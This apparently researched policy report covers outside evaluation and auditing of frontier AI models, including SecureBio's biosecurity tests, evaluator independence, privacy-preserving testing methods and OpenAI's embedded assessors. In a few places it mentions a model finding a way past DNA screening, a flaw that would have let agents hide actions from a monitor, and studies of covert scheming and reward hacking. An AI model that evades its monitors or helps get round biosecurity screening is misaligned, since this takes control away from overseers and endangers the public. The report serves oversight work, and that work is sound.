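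Readers can check whether SecureBio publishes its reports, states its funding and corrects its errors, as the rules require, but not whether the holdout set exists or what the comparisons with it have found. SecureBio could publish the gap between each model's two scores without revealing any questions.

### What SecureBio disclosed about GPT-5.5

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much an evaluator can disclose while keeping its questions private. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. That period includes six weekdays, whereas NPR reported that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days.

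The report describes what each test covers and gives the newer version's scores and refusal rates. Four of the tests consist of written questions.

| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% ± 0.3% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory methods | 56.2% ± 0.5% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% ± 0.2% | 0.1% |
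| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% ± 0.6% | 4.9% |

The model outscored every expert who had taken these tests except one, who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio. SecureBio notes that experts often answered only some of the questions. A comparison with any one expert may therefore be based on very few answers.

The margins of error look very small for tests of this size. SecureBio ran each question at least ten times, and the margins probably include only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The virology test has 322 questions, so a score of 52% has a standard error of up to about 2.8 percentage points if we treat the questions as a sample of all the virology problems SecureBio could have asked. For World Class Bio, which has 96 questions, the standard error is about 5 points. The smaller margins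 are suitable for judging whether a rerun would give the same score, but not how good the model is at virology.

SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks with software tools, and reported which harness and tools were used. In one task, the model had to design DNA sequences that would get past DNA sellers' safety screening. The model fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer, so the refusal rate alone would have led readers to underestimate how much it helped. On a set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions.

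Three of SecureBio's specialists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. They thought the refusals would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but that it might still help experts plan their work. Outsiders can see how much work went into this judgment but cannot check it. The report also says that SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would resist a determined user.

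The report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside evaluator's findings can depend on its access to the model. OpenAI let SecureBio test both the version it planned to release and a helpful-only version. The planned version refused the DNA screening task outright. The helpful-only version scored higher on it than any other model SecureBio had tested, and reliably found a known, though inconvenient, way past a commercial screening system. SecureBio's summary names neither the method nor the system. Without the helpful-only version, SecureBio would have learned that the model refused the task, but not whether it could do it. OpenAI also suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities, while SecureBio kept control of the evaluation method.

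GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio differs between the two reports. The first gives 53.2%, while the summary of the second puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. A later version of GPT-5.5 or a different harness could explain the gap. Readers could interpret such changes more easily if evaluators reported a version number and harness with every score.

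### The AEF-1 standard and the evaluator's independence

SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The standard appeared on 4 December 2025 and includes a checklist, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists SecureBio, METR and RAND among the Forum's eight founding members and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

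SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, describes how it meets the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. For example, SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its report if the access was insufficient. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts money that depends on the result.

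Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. By his account, its employment check overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, he imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who was asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a well-paid job.

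Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the Forum's 12 members in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He found that staff move between many of them and the AI industry, and that many have grown through donations from the effective altruism movement, which funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

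None of these ties shows that a published result is wrong, and most people with the necessary expertise have worked in or near the industry. The ties could also bias results in opposite directions. An evaluator that wants to keep a developer's goodwill may understate a danger, while one whose donors worry about catastrophe may exaggerate it. Readers could check the questions and marking of a public test for either bias, but with a private test they have to rely much more on the evaluator's independence.

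Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't prevent an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being invited back. Bucknall and colleagues also describe developers' leverage over evaluators. External evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raises a similar concern in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), pointing out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test.

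Using several evaluators could reduce the problem, since a developer would find it harder to influence all of them and readers could see where they disagreed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, asks developers to bring in multiple organisations and let them share their differences. Using several evaluators works only if they use different questions, because three organisations that ran the same virology test would all repeat any mistake in its answer key.

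### When each side needs what the other keeps secret

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest has to test someone else's model. Bucknall and colleagues call the difficulty this creates the mutual privacy problem and define it using sets.

Let Iₘ be everything the model's owner knows and Iₑ everything the evaluator knows. Each has a private set, Pₘ or Pₑ, which contains the things it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set. The evaluator's required set, Rₑ, contains things that the owner knows and the evaluator needs for the test. The owner's required set, Rₘ, contains things that the evaluator knows and the owner needs. Two conditions then describe a conflict:

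- Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ means that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private.
- Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅ means that the owner needs something the evaluator wants to keep private.

There is a privacy problem if either condition holds, and a mutual privacy problem if both do. The paper's explanation of the first condition mistakenly describes the second, in which the owner wants to know something that the evaluator wants to keep private. The symbols are consistent with the rest of the paper, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

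Training data is an example of the first condition. An evaluator may want to know whether a model was trained on the test questions, but the developer may have commercial, legal or privacy reasons not to share the data. The evaluator may also want the model's probabilities for each possible next word, because it can use them to calculate a precise score without running every question many times. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

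The second condition is less obvious, because the developer has no direct need to read the test. It does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluator's prompts, but this reveals the test questions. Much of the conflict would disappear if the developer could get the assurance another way.

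The problem doesn't arise in this form for models that anyone can download. An evaluator can run such a model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to show the developer its questions. It also doesn't have to ask for anything the developer wants to hide, unless it needs the training data.

### What an API exposes

Evaluators usually reach a private model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers. Encryption protects a question on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before an ordinary model can process it. The developer could therefore record every question and answer.

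Such a record would also undo much of the benefit of reporting only overall scores. A developer with it could have its own experts, or another model, mark each answer and identify the weak points.

ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual reasoning puzzles, has one fully private set and a separate "semi-private" set for commercial models. Its creators don't publish the semi-private puzzles, but they acknowledge that sending them through companies' APIs risks leaking them. Bucknall and colleagues give this risk as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set. The precaution protects the fully private set, but it also means that some of the models people most want to test are never tested on the most secure questions.

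Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store the data those customers send. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether developers applied such terms to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they kept the promise. Evaluators using an API also cannot prove which model is answering, so the developer could supply one version for the test and release another. A version number would help readers check whether the tested and released versions match, though they would still have to trust the developer to report it accurately. The number could be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about the model.

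### Technical ways to protect both sides

Bricman's hashed answer keys would let a developer grade its own model without seeing the correct answers, and anyone who ran the check could verify that the model had given the answer the experts agreed on. The developer would still see the questions, and Bricman's 2023 paper did not report a trial on a leading model of the time.

A simpler option would be for the evaluator to publish a hash of the complete file of questions, answers and scoring rules before a test, with random text added to the file to prevent guessing. A reviewer who later saw the file could confirm that nobody had changed it after seeing the model's results. This would take almost no effort, and the developer wouldn't have to cooperate.

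A trusted intermediary would see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needed to know. It could assure the developer that the evaluator had stayed within the agreed limits, and assure the evaluator that the developer had tested the right model and kept no copy of the questions. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to take the intermediary's word, and the questions could also leak from its records. Bucknall and colleagues discuss the idea as possible future work and expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control.

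Evaluators can also send a query to private data instead of asking for a copy. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this on a training dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, and described the steps in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI could then review the program and either approve it or ask for changes. After the search ran on the real data, EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

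The evaluators searched more than 200,000 documents for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The search found 79% of the relevant documents for a common soil bacterium but only 57% for influenza. About four out of five documents it returned for influenza were irrelevant. The organisers could calculate these figures because they knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching an unfamiliar dataset would find it much harder to tell how many relevant documents it had missed.

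The project showed that a data owner can answer an outsider's question without handing over the data. The demonstration used a prepared dataset and did not test a frontier model. The evaluator also had no proof that the search had run as specified on the promised data, a problem OpenMined left for future work. The method doesn't protect private test questions, because the data owner reads the query. An evaluator checking whether its questions were in the training data would have to include some of their text. The evaluator might instead send hashes of long phrases, which the owner would compare with hashes of phrases in the owner's documents. The owner would then learn little except which phrases it already had, but the search would miss reworded questions.

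Secure hardware comes closer to protecting both sides. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer, designed to keep even the computer's owner from seeing inside. The two sides would first agree on a program that runs the test. The chip would then sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program loaded into the enclave. Once both sides had checked the attestation, the developer would send in its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted. The program would decrypt them inside the enclave, run the test and release only the agreed results.

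The signed statement can prove to both sides which program ran. If the program also records a hash of the model, the evaluator can later check whether the developer released the same model. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and the security of its design. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early proof of concept. It was limited to benchmarks and required the owner to reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). They don't cite an example of its use on a frontier model.

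The more an enclave hides, the harder it is to find mistakes in a test. If only the final score comes out, the evaluator can't read the model's answers to see whether the scoring rejected a good one or whether the model cheated. Letting the evaluator read the answers would solve this, but the developer might object if the answers revealed too much about its model. An enclave is also a poor fit for expert red-teaming, because the specialist has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

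A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could publish a hash of its model, then prove that this exact model had achieved a certain score, without revealing the weights. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the developer or a chip maker. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing power than running the test.

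The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed keep the model secret but assume that its owner can see the whole audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's private questions. Future methods might prove that the company running an API had not logged those questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on this when they wrote. Such a proof would be hard to produce, because proving that a computation took place doesn't show that nobody copied the input first.

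None of these methods shows that the questions are good. An enclave would still run a test with a faulty answer key, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the resulting score. Hashed answer keys come closest, because they keep only the questions on which experts independently agreed, but experts can agree on the answer to a question that has nothing to do with the bottleneck. Someone with the right expertise has to read the test to find that kind of fault. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators and approve those that meet a certain standard, but its experts would also have to read the questions.

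## Auditors who inspect a developer's private evidence

An auditor starts from a claim the developer has made, such as "our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen", and checks the tests, records and reasoning behind it, whereas an evaluator runs its own test on the model and reports the results. For example, a biologist auditing a private test can find errors in the answer key without anyone publishing the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors need deep and secure access to information the public doesn't have.

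An evaluator with a good test may discover that a model is dangerous without learning that the developer's own test is broken, and the developer may then use the broken test on its next model. An auditor may find the broken test but learn nothing about abilities the developer never tested. Some organisations do both kinds of work. METR, for example, runs its own tests on new models, and in August 2026 it reported on OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face break-in.

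### From private records to a public conclusion

Suppose the developer in the imaginary biology example tests a second model on its 120 private questions. The developer's own rule requires stronger safeguards for a model that scores above 66. It announces that the model scored 62 and releases it without those safeguards.

An auditor would first break this claim into parts it can check separately. The questions must match the obstacle in the threat model, the marking must be right, the engineers must have tried hard to draw out the model's ability, and no other run can have scored higher. The auditor's biologists compare the questions with the private threat model, read the logs and re-mark all 120 answers. They find that the automated marker rejected six correct answers because the model had phrased them unusually, and that it accepted one wrong answer. The corrected score is 62 + 6 − 1 =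 67, one point above the threshold. The human baseline stays the same because specialists marked the human answers by hand.

The auditor can publish this finding without revealing any questions. It would report that the model scored 67 and that the developer's rule therefore requires the stronger safeguards. A careful auditor would add that chance could easily have raised or lowered the score by a point, and that it did not try to improve the prompts itself.

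Readers still can't check the seven disputed answers, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the auditor has expertise, access, independence and freedom to publish.

Auditors need expertise in the subject being tested. An accounting firm might have every record, no ties to the developer and permission to publish. It could confirm that the marking sheet adds up to 62 and that the developer set its threshold before the test. But if nobody at the firm could recognise a correct answer about a failed experiment, it would miss all seven errors and publish a clean report. The public would be worse off because it would have more confidence in a wrong score.

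Independent biologists may publish whatever they like, but the developer shows them only 20 answers. If the biologists chose the 20 at random, they would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing at least one of the six wrongly rejected answers, and could then demand to see more. The biologists might see none of the six if the developer chose the 20.

**Independence.** Suppose a specialist company can see everything and may publish everything, but the developer is its largest client. The company finds the six rejected answers. Whether an oddly phrased answer deserves a point is partly a matter of judgment, and the company agrees with the developer that two of the six should stay rejected. This makes the corrected score 65, which keeps the model below the threshold. The company hasn't lied, but readers can't tell that a different auditor would have reported 67.

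**Freedom to publish.** In this case, the auditor calculates a score of 67 but is allowed to tell only the developer. The audit could still prevent harm, because the developer might correct its marking and apply the safeguards. If it doesn't, the public will continue to believe the model scored 62.

Limits on access and publication are easier to deal with than a lack of expertise or dependence on the developer, because an honest auditor can disclose those limits. An auditor that lacks expertise may not know what it missed, and one that depends on the developer has a reason not to mention what it missed.

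### Time and publication terms in practice

Auditors also need enough time to examine the evidence. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent two days at OpenAI and later returned, for a total of six days, according to the magazine Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

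OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. It explains that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. One excerpt requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing anything from its work. Another defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. Under that wording, an assessor whose report OpenAI blocked would have trouble explaining why it could not publish. Several assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, did publish reports after OpenAI's review, but readers can't tell from those reports what, if anything, OpenAI asked them to remove.

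METR and Redwood accepted similar restrictions in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problems in its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

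OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive details. METR and Redwood had no right to say independently what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot was therefore much more useful to OpenAI than to anyone trying to judge it. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### Confirming, retesting and helping out

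The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by function. Confirmation means examining how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods that the outside assessor chooses. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. In this report's terms, confirmation is mostly auditing, robustness is evaluation, and supplementation is contract work that need not involve judging the developer.

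The Forum divides confirmation into three kinds of work.

| Type of confirmation | What the outsider does | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's test again | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the test measures the dangerous ability | Mistakes made while running the test |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the results to the safety claim | Differences between the documents and what staff actually do |

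Methodology review most directly addresses whether a private test is valid. In the Forum's examples, reviewers ask whether questions about laboratory protocols represent the real bottleneck in making a biological weapon, and whether a hacking exercise tests the ability to attack or merely to solve puzzles. Reviewers need to see the questions, the marking rubric and the developer's reasons for designing the test as it did.

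A holistic review may catch an error that replicating the test or reading its questions would not reveal. Reviewers may find, for example, that a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, which can make even a well-made test falsely reassuring.

The Forum thinks methodology reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the test. Early advice improves the test, but it also makes the reviewer partly responsible for it, so the same reviewer is poorly placed to judge it later. A developer could avoid this problem by using one group to improve the design and another to check the finished test, though the Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously.

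### How outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Its main example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Attackers can train such models further, so OpenAI had to test more than the versions it planned to release. It needed to know whether a malicious user could train them to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards.

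OpenAI tried to do this itself, using what it calls adversarial fine-tuning. Repeating the work would have required computing infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. So OpenAI gave outside assessors records of its test runs and details of the training. Over several weeks, the assessors looked for gaps in the evidence and recommended changes. OpenAI changed the final training process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

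This is a good use of an audit because the result depended on how well OpenAI had imitated a determined attacker. An assessor with a small budget might have trained the model badly, found nothing, and given false reassurance. The reviewers could instead point out what a better-equipped attacker would try.

The reviewers did not run the worst-case experiment themselves, so if OpenAI's engineers had made a mistake in the code, the reviewers would have had to spot it in the records. Publishing the recommendations and the reasons for rejecting some of them partly made up for this by giving readers a list of disagreements. Few model reports contain anything similar for a private test, although a sentence such as "reviewers asked us to add harder questions, and we did not have time" would not help an attacker.

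### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Two audits may reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take less and less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither of these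 upper levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

For now, a developer determined to deceive its auditor might succeed by hiding a run in which the model did well or by supplying a weaker model for inspection. This limits how much an audit can support a claim that a model is safe. However, honest mistakes are probably much more common than fraud, and an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit could catch many of them.

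The levels also apply to an audit as a whole rather than to any one test. An auditor could examine a company's security, governance and monitoring at AAL-2 and spend only an afternoon on the answer key of its biology test. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope as well as their level. A reader interested in one private test should check the scope first.

They also want every conclusion to carry an expiry condition, because a company may change a model, its safeguards or its software within days of an audit. An auditor could state, for instance, that its finding applies only to a certain version with a certain set of tools, and lapses when the developer changes either.

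*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outsiders receive into access to the model, information about it, and time. Its three access levels combine model access and information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outsiders send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
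| AL2 | Grey-box: outsiders also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A large improvement in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: outsiders have full access and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The time evaluators get with a model before release varies just as widely, from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

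Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with deeper access are less likely to overlook a dangerous ability, and that those with time to repeat their tests are less likely to report one that isn't there. The objections are that outsiders might leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and that supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. That seems plausible for documents, which banks and drug makers routinely show to inspectors. It is less certain for a helpful-only model that can assist with an attack, since someone may copy its answers without taking any files.

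Their framework is for evaluators, whereas an auditor of a private test mostly needs information: the questions, the rubric, the model's answers and a list of every run. Access to the model helps mainly with judging elicitation, because the auditor can try a few better prompts and see whether the score rises. If a developer offers deep access to its model but keeps its test closed, outside evaluators benefit but nobody can audit the test.

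### The 2026 pledges

OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development*, an early report on how developers could back up their claims, recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Progress toward such audits was slow until the Hugging Face break-in.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But correcting an error in the marking of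 a private test doesn't undo a release decision based on the old score, so the assessor should publish the original error as well as the correction.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

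### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Does it check OpenAI's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Partly, by reviewing results and running its own tests |
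| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Indirectly, by looking for failures that OpenAI's tests missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Yes |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No, it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

Transluce's assignment is the closest to an audit of a private test. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for both the company and the public. The two organisations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted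 in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

All four agreements concern alignment and safeguards. None assigns an assessor to check a dangerous-capability test in biology or hacking, so the public won't learn from them whether such a test's answer key is right. An error in an alignment test could be just as serious, but reviewers can check alignment tests without expertise in virology.

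Apollo Research has the most detailed publication terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right that METR and Redwood did not have in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

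Apollo finds it harder to publish what it learns in conversation, because it must either establish the fact independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was important.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics said the agreements were much narrower than Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. At least for Apollo, OpenAI lists the employees its assessors may speak with. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

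In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. It may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners.

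OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

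The agreements can provide deep access to particular systems and still fall short of what Altman promised. An employee wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague or have to leave after six weeks. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it started small but not why Altman promised more.

The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is checking. Finding a wrong answer in a biology test takes the test and a biologist, and internal messages would add little. But an auditor can't tell whether the developer left tests out of its report without learning that those tests exist, and employees are most likely to mention them. If the developer chooses which employees the auditor meets, it can keep the auditor away from anyone who might mention those tests without refusing any request for documents.

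### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel able to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reasons a pretext and worried that OpenAI would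 use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. The three fired researchers published a letter asking the company to keep working with outside assessors.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was not more specific. In its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it had also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, cited people familiar with the matter who said the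 researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, because OpenAI has not described what the researchers shared and the researchers can't show what the company's investigation found. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so Balesni's specific fear did not come true. However, METR got a narrower assignment than it wanted.

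On either account, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with auditors. The researchers' colleagues have learned either that a mistake in sharing information can get them fired or, worse, that they can be fired without breaking a clear rule. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews among the evidence that auditors should receive, but auditors will learn little from them if employees are afraid to answer. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing, before an audit begins, what its staff may tell the auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

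### Who pays the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline the offer. It says payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also argues that the field needs stable funding, which is reasonable, since careful work by specialists is expensive.

Bak-Coleman described an incentive for evaluators to soften their findings in the hope of being invited back. A fixed fee doesn't remove that incentive. Refusing payment doesn't remove it either, because the auditor still depends on the developer for access.

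Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They want standard terms for all audits, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect. In one such model, all the large developers would pay into a fund and someone else would choose the auditor. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors", based on the American body that oversees the accounting firms of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

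Some of the people who wrote these proposals work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposals. That is a reason to examine them carefully, but stricter rules on independence would also apply to these organisations.

OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's case shows why both are needed. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. An assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its assessment looks more like a supplement to their work than an audit. A conflict of interest does less damage in that role.

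### What law and voluntary codes require

Requiring developers to hire an auditor may have little effect on the quality of their private tests. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its policy would look for a dated report and the responsible committee's signature, and would pass the company even if the test consisted of thirty easy questions with a faulty answer key.

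The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to letting outsiders examine the test itself. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them and enough time. The code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a signatory could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators send prompts to the model and giving them minimal information. Outsiders could audit a developer's private test only if the information they received included its questions, marking and records, which the code doesn't guarantee.

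The White House accord is more likely to lead to checks of company procedure. OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A capability test could count as a control, since it determines when other safeguards apply, but a company could define the term to cover only measures such as filters and access permissions. The company's definition matters a great deal because the accord is voluntary.

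Illinois SB 315 also provides for audits from 2028. If auditors only have to confirm that a developer complies with its own safety framework, they will be checking procedure. They could also check test quality where the framework makes a commitment about it, such as having independent specialists check every answer key. Developers would then have a reason to keep such commitments vague.

Two California bills deal mainly with who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers' handling of risk. AB 1405, introduced the same year by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Such rules can make auditors more independent and perhaps more expert, but they don't by themselves entitle an auditor to see test questions or publish errors. SB 813 would leave the certifying bodies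 to decide whether to examine the quality of private tests.

Legislators could impose a more direct duty on developers that rely on a private test to decide whether to release a model. Each developer would have to let specialists it did not choose examine a random sample of the test's questions, the model's answers and the marking. The specialists would then publish how many errors they found and whether correcting them would move the model across the threshold.

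## Reproducing a result without the original questions

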